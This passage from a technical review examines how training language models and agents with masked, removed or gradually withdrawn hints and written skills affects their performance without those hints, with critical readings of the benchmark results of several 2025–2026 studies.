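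A quarter of the problems in these runs had no prefix. Once the model begins to solve some of those, ordinary reinforcement learning can improve it further, so the benchmark scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the prefixed problems alone. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments in which every training problem had a prefix. They drew prefix lengths from a fixed range and measured accuracy at all lengths, including zero. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. With only very long prefixes, transfer was slower, but there was still a measurable gain after 800 steps. These experiments are the main evidence for back-generalization, and they are better evidence of transfer than the benchmark scores because the model never trained on a problem without a prefix.

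The theory behind PrefixRL doesn't predict this result. It describes a model that first learns to finish a solution from a long prefix, then from shorter ones, until it can start from the beginning. This requires prefixes of many lengths, but the main experiments used no prefixes shorter than 40%. Some of the learning must have carried over to positions where training never started.

To see what carried over, Setlur and colleagues trained on prefixes of a single solution and counted keywords that indicate a strategy. At the start of training on one problem, about 90% of responses to the prefixed version mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the prefixes. These mentions became rarer during training, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet, initially in under 2% of responses, became more common, so the model was not just learning to repeat the hint. Responses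 to the problem without a prefix shifted in the same direction, although the model never trained on that version.

Setlur and colleagues infer that the updates changed internal representations shared by both versions of the problem. This is plausible, but they counted keywords on only two problems and didn't examine the representations.

They also tried putting a different problem and its full solution in the context. The base model had a pass@32 below 1% on every problem. When two problems needed the same strategy, training on the first with the second in context raised pass@4 to 63% on the first and 60% on the second. Training on the first problem alone raised its pass@4 to only 18%, with limited transfer to the second. Unrelated pairs showed no such gains.

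The 60% is less surprising given that the model had a complete solution to the second problem in its context throughout training. The results on unrelated pairs suggest that having a solution in context isn't enough on its own. But when the problems were related, the model could have reused parts of that solution in its own response, which the mask does not cover.

### Restating the hint

POPE takes its prefixes from solutions written by people. Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried several evenly spaced prefixes and kept the shortest one that led to a success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contains the problem, the prefix and an instruction to study the partial solution and continue it. As in PrefixRL, the prefix is a masked hint.

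Half of the hard training prompts include a prefix. On these, the model learns to finish a solution from a promising intermediate point. On the other half, it is rewarded for reaching such a point without help, which would have earned nothing before it could finish from there. Qu and colleagues call combining these two abilities stitching.

The table gives pass@1 percentages without prefixes. The hard problems are the training problems, and all the trained models used GRPO.

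| Training problems | Prefixes in training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | no | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | no | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard | yes | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | no | 8.2 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | yes | 14.3 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | no | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | yes | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

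Prefixes helped in every comparison, but how much depended on the other problems in the training set. With only hard problems, plain GRPO had already raised the score from 0.6% to 13.6%, and prefixes added another 2 points. They raised pass@16 more, from 32.9% to 42.5%, so the model was solving a wider range of problems. When the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, the score on the hard ones was 2.2% without prefixes and 14.0% with them. Much of the prefixes' value in mixed training seems to come from preventing the easy problems from crowding out the hard ones.

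These comparisons don't include a run with a prefix on every hard prompt, so they can't show how much the unprefixed half contributes. Setlur and colleagues' experiments suggest that some transfer would happen without that half.

Qu and colleagues suggest that training with a prefix helps on the plain problem because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so their responses to the prefixed problem pass through states close to those they might reach from the plain one. To reduce this overlap, they told the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution. The model trained with this instruction solved more problems with the prefix than under the original instruction, but its pass@32 without the prefix was lower. In an example they examined, it also made little use of the prefix's ideas when it answered the plain problem.

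This experiment shows that changing how the model uses a masked hint can improve the hinted score while reducing transfer. The lower transfer could come from less overlap, from less training on the hint's content, or from both. When a model restates a step from the prefix, the restatement is part of its response, so those tokens have a mask value of 1. In the earlier toy example, a response beginning "split 17 into 10 and 7" would make the hint's content a target even though the original hint tokens were masked. POPE's usual instruction encourages such restatements by asking the model to identify the steps it has been given, while the modified instruction forbids them.

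Masking alone doesn't guarantee that a model never trains on a hint's contents, since the model may restate them. The restated tokens are still conditioned on the prefix, though, so the model may learn only to copy from it.

This might help explain why Agrawal and colleagues found so little benefit from PrefixRL. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, while Setlur and colleagues first trained their Llama model on long reasoning traces. If transfer depends on going back over earlier steps, models that give short, direct solutions should benefit less. The two studies also differ in their data and training settings, so this is only a guess.

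Qu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions. This left the model at 2.0% on the hard problems and reduced its AIME score to 33.9%, well below its starting score. The solutions were poor targets for this model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss mask because the training method also changed.

### Placing the hint in the question or the answer

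Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, compared two places to put the hint. They trained models that read images and text on 7,840 geometry problems, using the first steps of a correct solution as hints. In one version, they added the steps to the question with an instruction to follow the hint. In the other, they left the question unchanged and began the model's answer with the same kind of hint. The scores below are accuracy percentages for a 7B Qwen2-VL model, tested without hints on three sets of geometry problems.

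| Training | Geo170K | MathVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 38.46 | 48.82 | 42.24 |
| Hint in the question | 41.64 | 47.17 | 39.66 |
| Hint at the start of the answer | 45.62 | 52.77 | 43.97 |

Putting the hint in the answer was better on all three tests. Compared with plain GRPO, putting the hint in the question raised the score on Geo170K and lowered it on the other two, although Huang and colleagues say that hints in the question severely degrade performance. The drop on MMStar, from 42.24 to 39.66, may be only three questions, because all the MMStar scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 116.

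They give two reasons for the difference. The model sometimes ignored a hint in the question and started from scratch, and the wording of the question differed between training and testing. The second reason needs qualifying, because a hint at the start of the answer is also missing during testing. But a model can write similar first steps itself, whereas it won't encounter an instruction to follow a hint in normal use. Continuing from the opening of an answer may therefore be better practice for questions without hints.

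The two versions may also differ in what the model learns to write. The paper's loss conditions each response token on the hint, which suggests that the hint is masked, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether hint tokens at the start of the answer are masked. If those tokens were training targets, the model would also have learned to write correct first steps, so we can't assume the comparison isolates the effect of hint placement.

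POPE puts hints in the prompt and still outperforms plain GRPO, so hints in the prompt are not always harmful. But POPE also trains on the same problems without hints, and it includes instructions for using the partial solution given as a hint. Either of these might compensate for the mismatch between training with hints and testing without them.

Giving the model the first quarter of every solution improved accuracy on Geo170K, but giving it half or three quarters lowered accuracy. The main version of Hint-GRPO therefore samples three groups for each problem: one with no hint, one with a third of the solution steps, and one with two thirds. It trains on the first group that contains a correct answer. This raised average accuracy over seven geometry tests from 33.92% to 37.60% for the 7B model, and from 36.83% to 40.88% for a 3B model. Hint-GRPO samples up to three times as many rollouts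 as plain GRPO, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempts.

### Hints written during training

A prefix can only reveal the beginning of a solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* instead has the model read a reference solution and write a short plan, which it then receives as a hint. The method, SAGE, first samples a group of rollouts without a hint. If they all fail, it adds a weak hint and samples again, increasing the detail through up to three levels until a rollout succeeds. SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, raises a problem's hint level by one if the model's success rate on that problem was below 35% in the previous pass over the data.

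The plan is another masked hint, and the model writes new plans as it improves. In a test on 4,500 very hard problems, up-to-date plans worked better than plans written before training, even when the model had ten of the earlier plans for each problem.

In the same experiment, the average score over six mathematics tests was 59.2% with masked hints and 56.5% with removed ones. The paper describes no importance correction for the removed hints, so this is further evidence against deleting the hint without a correction, but not against the corrected update in OC-GRPO.

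*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* introduces HiLL, which trains a second model, based on Qwen3-4B, to write the hints. When every rollout on a question fails, the hint writer is given the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. HiLL tries each hint on the model that has to solve the problem, then trains that model on the rollouts from the best one, with the hint masked.

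HiLL chooses between hints partly by their hint reliance $\rho_c$, the average of $\log(Q(y)/P(y))$ over correct hinted responses, with $Q$ and $P$ again the probabilities with and without the hint. It is near zero if those responses are about equally likely either way, and large if they depend heavily on the hint. It splits into two parts:

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{q}{p}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

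The first part measures how much the hint raises the success rate, from $p$ to $q$. The second part, a KL divergence, measures how far the hint shifts the model towards correct solutions that it would be less likely to write unaided. This divergence is never negative, which gives the transfer bound described earlier.

With $\hat\rho_c$ for the version that divides by response length, the hint writer's reward is

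$$\big(1-\hat q^{\,G}-(1-\hat q)^G\big)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho_c,0)}{T}\right),$$

where $\hat q$ is the measured success rate with the hint and $T=0.3$. The first factor favours hints that lead to both successes and failures. The second favours hints whose correct responses remain likely without them.

One geometry problem was to find the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. HiLL's 18-word hint suggested writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating it, and one rollout in eight succeeded. A version of HiLL without the second factor wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and told the model which equations to write, and three in eight succeeded. The first factor is about 0.66 for the short hint and 0.98 for the long one, so the short hint gets the higher reward only if its reliance per token is at least 0.12 lower than the long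 hint's.

But low reliance doesn't always mean that a hint is strategic. In another example, about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, HiLL's hint mentioned "a result just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25. HiLL rejects hints that give away the final answer, but this approximate answer evidently passed. Dividing by length makes this kind of leak hard to detect. If a hint raises the probability of one answer token from 0.05 to 0.90 and leaves the other 499 tokens unchanged, the reliance is only 0.006 per token and the second factor is still 0.98.

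SAGE and HiLL used the same 15,000 training problems, so their results can go in one table. Each score is the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests given without hints. Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method, takes its hints from a stronger model, in this case GPT-5.2.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
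| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0 | 41.9 | 68.9 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HiLL without the reliance factor | 23.7 | 42.7 | – |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 | – |

SAGE beat plain GRPO by 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points, and HiLL beat it by 2.7 and 3.1. These are modest gains for a lot of extra computation. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO on the 7B model. HiLL took about 2.6 times as long per step on that model and 3.8 times as long on the 3B one. SAGE-Light took only 1.2 times as long, but its gains were smaller, between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Both papers report results from the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, which probably makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.

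Removing the reliance factor lowered HiLL's score by 0.9 points on the 3B model and 1.5 on the 7B model. Both versions greatly reduced the number of groups in which every rollout failed, but hint reliance rose steadily during training only in the version without the factor. This supports the idea that hints transfer better when they leave more of the work to the model. The comparison between the two versions is also more reliable than HiLL's lead over SAGE, because HiLL took SAGE's scores from the earlier paper.

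In PrefixRL, learning transferred to problems without prefixes, even though reliance on the prefixes should be very high. They contain up to 80% of a solution, often including the key step, so a continuation would make little sense without them. The transfer is consistent with HiLL's bound, which only gives a minimum success rate without the hint. High reliance removes the guarantee of transfer but doesn't rule it out. Transfer was slower from very long prefixes, which fits HiLL's account.

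### Strategy or practice

A model trained with hints receives part of a solution or some advice, and it also receives rewards on hard problems where a model trained with plain GRPO receives none. Its higher score when tested without hints could come from learning the hinted strategy, or from practice at finishing difficult problems, which might improve general habits such as checking a calculation or trying a second approach.

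Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Scaf-GRPO also gives hints when every attempt fails, yet it scored slightly below plain GRPO on all three models. In HiLL's ablation, changing which hints the model received changed its score, even though both versions produced many successes. The hinted strategy can't explain everything either, because the model in Setlur and colleagues' experiment moved away from the theorem in its prefixes and still improved.

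SAGE's 1.3-point gain in test average on Qwen3-4B is also hard to attribute to newly solved problems. Plain GRPO found at least one correct rollout for 98.7% of the training problems, and SAGE raised this only to 99.0%. Hints may have helped by making correct rollouts more frequent on problems that plain GRPO solved only occasionally.

An experiment could separate the effect of the hint's strategy from the effect of practice by giving the unhinted model the same number of successes on the same problems. This would take a lot of compute, because a problem with a success rate of 0.001 takes about 1,000 attempts per success. An experiment that needs less compute could compare two hints that raise the success rate equally but suggest different strategies, then check which strategy the model uses on new problems without hints.

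None of these studies isolates the effect of the loss mask. Doing so would require two training runs on the same hinted rollouts, one with the hint tokens included in the loss and one with them masked. ADHint does train on its prefix tokens, but it also reweights their gradients, so comparing its scores with those of POPE or PrefixRL would not show the mask's effect.

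## Agents trained with written skills and tested after the skills are removed

A written skill describes a procedure for many tasks, whereas a hint for a mathematics problem usually helps only with that problem. A model that learns a skill can therefore use it on tasks it never trained on. Developers give skills to agents, which are models that work over many steps by calling tools or issuing commands. For example, one skill for the household tasks in ALFWorld is to search every plausible surface or container once before going back to any of them.

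Written skills take up space in the context at every step, and they help only when the agent loads them. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3.35 million recorded agent runs and found that in only 3.2% of them the agent successfully loaded a skill and then continued to act. Several groups have therefore tried to train the behaviour that skills describe into the model's weights.

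### Context distillation

Liu and colleagues trace context distillation to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022), whose work distilled prompts, instructions, demonstrations and explanations. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the task $x$ and the extra context $c$. Another copy, the student, reads only $x$. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

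where $\pi_0$ is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and $y$ is a response that the teacher writes. The loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it carries more information than the single token that the teacher chose.

In the earlier toy example, "60" has a probability of 0.90 with the hint and 0.05 without it. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the loss at that position starts at about 2.38 and reaches zero only when the student gives "60" a probability of 0.90 from the question alone.

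The two copies start with the same weights, so any difference between their predictions comes from $c$. If the student could also read $c$, the loss would be zero from the start. With $c$ deleted from its input, the student can match the teacher only by changing its weights.

But the student can learn only what it can predict from $x$. If the same task appears with different contexts, the student minimizes its loss by averaging the teacher's predictions over them. It can therefore learn a general habit, such as checking a value before using it, but not a database address that differs from user to user.

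The loss also trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, but in normal use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy context distillation, which Liu and colleagues credit to Ye and colleagues (2026), samples $y$ from the student instead. The teacher predicts each next token from the context and the student's text so far, and the student learns to match those predictions. If the student begins its answer to "17 × 6" with "100 +", it learns what the teacher would write next. The ordinary method would rarely train on that opening, because a teacher with the hint would rarely write it.

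*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied context distillation to an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B. The agent answered questions from databases (ToolQA) and did office work across applications such as email and spreadsheets (OfficeBench). In the first round, the teacher solved tasks with hints written for each type of task, and the student learned to produce the same reasoning and code without most of the hints.

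They then ran the student without hints, looked for recurring mistakes and wrote a corrective hint for each. A language model found the steps where each mistake occurred. The agent produced new actions at those steps with the hint in its prompt, and they trained the next student on those actions with the hint removed. The situations in these later rounds come from the student's own runs, as in on-policy distillation, but the hinted model still writes the actions. The scores are percentages of test tasks solved.

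| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with hints for the right type of task | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| Untrained, with all hints in one prompt | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| After round 1, no hints | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| After round 2, no hints | 95.7 | 87.3 |
| After round 3, no hints | 97.9 | 90.3 |

After one round of corrections, the student still scored below its teacher. It matched the teacher after two rounds, which used 32 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The study did not include a control model trained for as long on successful runs without hints, so some of the gain could come from practice on the tasks.

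Alakuijala and colleagues trained agents on two of four types of database and tested them on the other two, with uneven results. The trained agents averaged 76.7% success on Airbnb questions, compared with 50.3% for an untrained agent that had the tool descriptions in its prompt. On flight questions, the trained agents did worse than the untrained one, at 46.1% compared with 49.4%. On the remaining two types, the difference was about two points or less.

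### Withdrawing skills in stages

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without a separate teacher. The agent starts training with every skill in its context and finishes with none. The six skill files for ALFWorld cover general advice and particular jobs such as heating or cleaning an object. To save tokens, the method turns the skills and the record of earlier steps into an image, which a vision-language model reads. The agent never learns to write the skills, and the paper describes no step that deletes them before the update, so each skill acts as a masked hint while it is active.

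The number of skills allowed at each stage, the budget, shrinks in equal steps. With $N$ skill files and $N_S$ stages, the budget at stage $s$ is

$$M^{(s)}=\left\lceil N\,\frac{N_S-s}{N_S-1}\right\rceil.$$

For six files and three stages, the budgets are 6, 3 and 0 files. Every ten training steps, the method tests the current model on a set of validation tasks matched to each file, once with skills and once without. The difference in accuracy is the file's helpfulness, $\Delta_k$. The method drops every file whose helpfulness is zero or negative and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the budget. In the last third of training there are no skills, so the agent trains on the prompts it will receive in normal use.

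The rule has two weaknesses. The published algorithm measures $\Delta_k$ by comparing all the active skills with none, so a useless file can be kept because another file helps on its tasks. The rule also uses only the gap between two scores, so by Wang and colleagues' proof it can't distinguish a skill the agent has mastered from one it can't use yet. In Lu and colleagues' runs, helpfulness was low at first, rose as the agent learned to follow the skills, and then fell towards zero, so the rule could remove a file before the agent had learned to use it.

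The table gives average success rates on ALFWorld for the 3-billion-parameter model under different training schedules.

| Training | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| Budget 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Budget 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| No skills at any stage | – | 78.9 |
| Unhelpful files not dropped | 81.6 | 78.9 |
| Files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |

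The agent trained with the shrinking budget did slightly better without skills than with them, and 9 points better than the agent that never had any. This is good evidence that training with skills can leave a lasting benefit, because the two agents were trained with the same method and differed in whether they had skills during training.

When the budget stayed at six, removing the skills cut success by 13.3 points and left the agent 6.3 points below the one trained without skills. Another run kept the full set of skills throughout, without filtering it, and lost 12.3 points when they were removed. Most of the loss under the fixed budget came from a few kinds of task. Success at heating objects fell from 95.2% to 25.8% and at cooling objects from 74.1% to 36.7%, while success at cleaning them rose from 97.0% to 100%.

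The five-stage schedule's result is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues argue that smaller changes between stages should keep training stable, yet this more gradual schedule scored 16.8 points below the three-stage one when tested without skills. Only the last fifth of its training was without skills, which might have been too little practice. But it scored just as low with skills, so dependence on them can't be the whole explanation. The random-choice result is also odd if that run used the same 6, 3, 0 budget, because a third of its training would have been without skills and it still had a 13.7-point gap. Lu and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so some of these results may be due to variation between runs.

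Results on other tasks also favour SKILL0, but less evenly. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the 3B model succeeded on 66.4% of 128 tasks without skills and 64.1% with them, a difference of three tasks. AgentOCR, a method with the same kind of image context but no skills, reached 56.3%. On seven sets of search questions, SKILL0 averaged 6.6 points more than AgentOCR, but most of this gain came from one set, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 63.7 and AgentOCR 24.0. The average gain on the other six was 1.0 point.

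### When keeping the instructions worked better

In *ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), withdrawing a strategy instruction during training made the agent worse. The instruction specified a strategy such as answering directly, asking for missing information, confirming a request before acting, or giving progress updates. It was meant to make comparisons within each GRPO group fairer. A reward model may score progress updates higher than clarifying questions even when both are suitable, and a group that mixed strategies would then reward the higher-scoring style.

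Tong and colleagues formalise this by splitting the variance of the reward into a part between strategies, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$, and a part within each strategy, $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$. For a group of $N$ rollouts, the variance of the advantage is

$$\left(\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}+\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

If all the rollouts follow the same strategy, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ drops out.

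Tong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these instructions and tested one finished checkpoint on simulated customer-service tasks. Its average score was 39.85 with an instruction suited to the task, 39.58 with a random instruction and 41.73 with none. The finished agent clearly doesn't need the instructions, but suitable and random ones gave almost the same score, so the instructions may never have had much effect on success. They don't report this comparison for the model before training. The scores also measure only completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agent had learned to choose suitable strategies without being told.

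They also tried removing the instructions during training. The averages below cover the same five tests, without instructions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without instructions | 33.4 |
| ARC, instructions always present | 41.7 |
| ARC, chance of dropping the instruction rises during training | 34.4 |
| ARC, instruction dropped 20% of the time | 33.8 |

Removing the instructions from one prompt in five eliminated almost the whole benefit. Tong and colleagues attribute this to rollouts that departed from the assigned strategy, which were more numerous in both runs with removal. The loss still seems large given that four prompts in five kept their instructions, and the study doesn't report repeated training runs.

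ARC's result is consistent with SKILL0's finding that keeping skills throughout training harms the agent when it works without them. A skill describes how to do the task, so training can make the agent rely on it. ARC's instructions specify which of several acceptable ways to do the task, and an agent without them can still choose one. Keeping the instructions helps because it improves comparisons during training, which the agent doesn't need afterward.

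### Deleting the skill before the update

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on actions it took with a skill in its context, but computes the probabilities of those actions without the skill. The agent first trains with ordinary reinforcement learning, using GiGPO, and then summarises its successful runs into short skills, each with a strategy and a condition for using it. It then attempts each task with and without retrieved skills, and the method keeps the skills that raise the average reward.

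In the final phase, SIRI adds a loss on actions from the skill-guided runs:

$$L_{\text{skill}}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_j w_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x^-_j,y_{<j})}{Z}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the response tokens in a batch, $y_{<j}$ is the part of the same response before token $y_j$, $x^-_j$ is the context at that step with the skill deleted, and $Z$ is the number of tokens with a nonzero weight. The weight $w_j$ is nonzero only if the token belongs to an executable action, the skill-guided runs on that task beat the plain ones on average, and the action's advantage is positive. It is then proportional to that advantage.

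SIRI removes the hint without an importance correction, which made training unstable for both Nath and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues. SIRI may avoid this problem because its extra loss only makes good actions more likely and never lowers the probability of failed responses written with the skill in context. GiGPO training also continues alongside this extra loss.

This loss gives no weight to the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't teach the agent to mention a skill it can no longer see. But the reasoning seems to stay in context for the action that follows. If the reasoning restates the skill, the agent can still learn an action that depends on the skill's content, even though the skill has been removed.

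Before the final phase, SIRI's 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 80.5% of WebShop tasks with skills and 71.9% without them. GiGPO alone reached 72.8%, so the skills had not yet improved the unaided agent. After the final phase, the agent reached 81.3% without skills. On ALFWorld, SIRI scored 93.0%, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO. SKILL0's 7B model scored 89.8%, slightly below GiGPO, though it worked from compressed images.

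The rise from 71.9% to 81.3% between an earlier and a later checkpoint is the best evidence that SIRI's final phase helps. But He and colleagues don't report a run that replaces that phase with the same amount of further GiGPO training, so they can't separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of additional training.

SkillCore deletes skills from recorded runs and fine-tunes a model on the edited runs with ordinary supervised training, so it needs no new attempts at the tasks. Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to find successful runs in which the agent had applied a broadly useful skill. They removed the call that loaded the skill, the returned text, any announcement that the agent was using it, and later visits to the skill's files. Where the skill was too mixed in with other text to delete, Claude rewrote the passage. After automated checks, 10,037 edited runs remained.

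The control was training on the same runs with the skills left in. The test had 348 tasks, each starting just before the point where the original agent had loaded a skill. Claude compared each model's continuation with that of the untrained model and scored both from 1 to 5.

| Training | Preferred to untrained, 8B | Preferred to untrained, 72B | Tried to load a skill, 8B | Tried to load a skill, 72B |
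|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Skills left in | 58.9% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| Skills removed | 82.8% | 62.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

Removing the skills gave much better results at both sizes. But the two training sets differ in more than the skill text. The loss covers everything the agent wrote, including the calls that load skills, so the control learned to make those calls. The test starts where the original agent loaded a skill, and each model gets at most three rounds to show progress. The control may have scored badly because it spent a round trying to load a skill.

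It is also unclear how much the models learned about particular skills. The 8B model's continuations won 82.2% of comparisons when the skill was absent from the training set, almost the same as its overall rate of 82.8%. The model may have learned procedures that apply beyond any one skill, or mostly learned to get on with the task, or benefited from training on runs that Claude had already rated highly. A control model trained on good runs that never used a skill would help separate these explanations.

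The average score rose by 1.23 points for the 8B model and 0.45 for the 72B model, which Liu and colleagues report as gains of 54.4% and 16.0%. These percentages are hard to compare across training methods because the untrained model's baseline score varied. They imply that the untrained 8B model averaged about 2.26 when Claude compared it with the skills-removed model and 2.56 when Claude compared it with the control, even though its continuations were the same both times.

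### Keeping the agent able to use its prompt

An agent that learns to work without skills may stop looking for information it still needs. Liu and colleagues tested this on 228 tasks that depended on private information, external systems or other task-specific resources. After training on edited runs alone, the 8B model called a skill on 13.2% of these tasks, down from 50.0%. The 72B model's rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%.

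Adding 25 unedited runs for every 100 edited ones restored the original rates. This mixture is SkillCore's default, but it lowered the 8B model's win rate against the untrained model from 82.8% to 75.9%, and the 72B model's from 62.4% to 54.9%. The gains in average score fell to 42.8% for the 8B model and 7.3% for the 72B model. The gains of 54.4% and 24.8% in the paper's abstract come from models trained without the unedited runs, and the 72B figure also uses a larger set of edited runs.

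*Memento No More* deals with the same risk by leaving a few hints in. It divides the hints into sections and drops each section from the student's context with probability 0.9. Alakuijala and colleagues do this so that the student keeps practising how to use new information in its prompt, sees different combinations of hints in each pass over the data, and doesn't have to absorb every hint at once.

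They tested several drop rates after the first round of training. The unaided OfficeBench scores are below, with standard errors from three test trials.

| Chance of dropping each section | OfficeBench success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 76.4 ± 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 82.8 ± 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |

A deletion rate of 0.9 worked best on both benchmarks, but on OfficeBench its lead over deleting every hint (a rate of 1.0) was only about one standard error. Alakuijala and colleagues found no loss on general tests of coding and mathematics after training at 0.9. They don't report those tests for an agent trained at 1.0, so it isn't clear that the remaining hints preserved the agent's coding and mathematics abilities.

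### Gradual, random and immediate removal

No study here compares all three ways of removing help on the same skills and tasks. SKILL0's schedules are the most useful test of gradual withdrawal. They support ending with a period without skills, but they don't show that the withdrawal has to be gradual. Lu and colleagues report no run with a budget of 6, 6, 0, which would keep every skill for two stages and then remove them all at once. The poor result for five stages also gives no reason to prefer smaller steps. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, fading out the hints left no detectable benefit, so a gradual schedule doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit.

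Random dropping worked well in *Memento No More*, where it removed most of the hints, and badly in ARC, where it removed a few of the instructions. The two methods use the text for different purposes and train differently, so their drop rates aren't comparable. SIRI and SkillCore delete skills from the training text in one step, and both produced agents that did well without them. SIRI's agents had practised with and without skills before the skills were deleted, while SkillCore trained on runs that other agents had completed.

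None of these studies fully separates the effect of masking a skill from the loss while keeping it in context from the effect of deleting it. SKILL0 changes whether the agent has skills when it attempts the task, so its schedules also change which attempts the agent learns from. SkillCore comes closer because both versions start from the same runs, but its control also learns to call skills. Masking those calls and the announcements around them, while leaving the skill text in context, would remove that difference. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* found that masked hints worked better than removed ones, but it used mathematics problems and applied no importance correction when the hints were removed.

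*Memento No More* varies how often hints are dropped from the student's context while keeping the teacher's responses the same. In this controlled comparison of mixtures of masked and removed hints, results do not improve steadily as the share of removed hints rises. The comparison can't be extended to hints that are always present, because the student would then start with the same weights and context as its teacher, and the distillation loss would be zero.

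## What trained models write after the hints are gone

A hint can still affect a trained model's text after it is removed. The model may adopt the hinted strategy, repeat the hint's wording, refer to a hint that isn't there, or do all three in one response. Suppose a model trained with the hint "split 17" now sees only "17 × 6". If it answers "60 + 42 = 102", it has adopted the strategy. If it first writes "split 17", it is repeating the wording. If it writes "as the hint suggests, split 17", it is also referring to the absent hint.

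How the loss treats a hint roughly indicates which traces of it to expect. If the hint is masked but stays in the context, the model is trained to refer to it only when it is present. If the hint is removed, the model is trained to produce any references to it that remain in the response, with nothing in the context to support them. If the hint is itself a target, training makes its wording more probable.

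### References to a deleted skill

In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for references to skills that were missing from the prompt. They are a different group from the one behind SkillCore. They gave Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters a written skill and had them attempt tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles where the agent could write and run code. They kept the successful runs, deleted the skill from the prompts and fine-tuned each model on what it had written.

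In one of these runs, the agent found that a file was missing and wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." The guidance was in its context at the time. After the deletion, the sentence is still a training target, so the update makes the model more likely to cite guidance that isn't in its context. The words "according to the task guidance" are also improbable without the skill, and improbable target tokens tend to produce large gradients.

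Between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful runs contained at least one reference that lost its support in this way. Asking the agent not to mention the skill raised the share of runs with such references from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, partly because some responses then cited that instruction.

The table shows results for the trained agents working without skills. "Kept" means the skill stayed in the training prompt as a masked hint, and "removed" means it was deleted. "Removed, masked" is Liu and colleagues' method, which also masks sentences that refer to the skill. "References" is the percentage of test runs with at least one reference to absent guidance.

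| Task and model | Success, kept | Success, removed | Success, removed, masked | References, kept | References, removed | References, removed, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 76.3 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| WebShop, 4B | 35.4 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 1.4 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| ARC, 4B | 5.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 74.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 2.2 | 33.9 | 1.8 |
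| WebShop, 9B | 43.0 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC, 9B | 20.0 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 10.3 |

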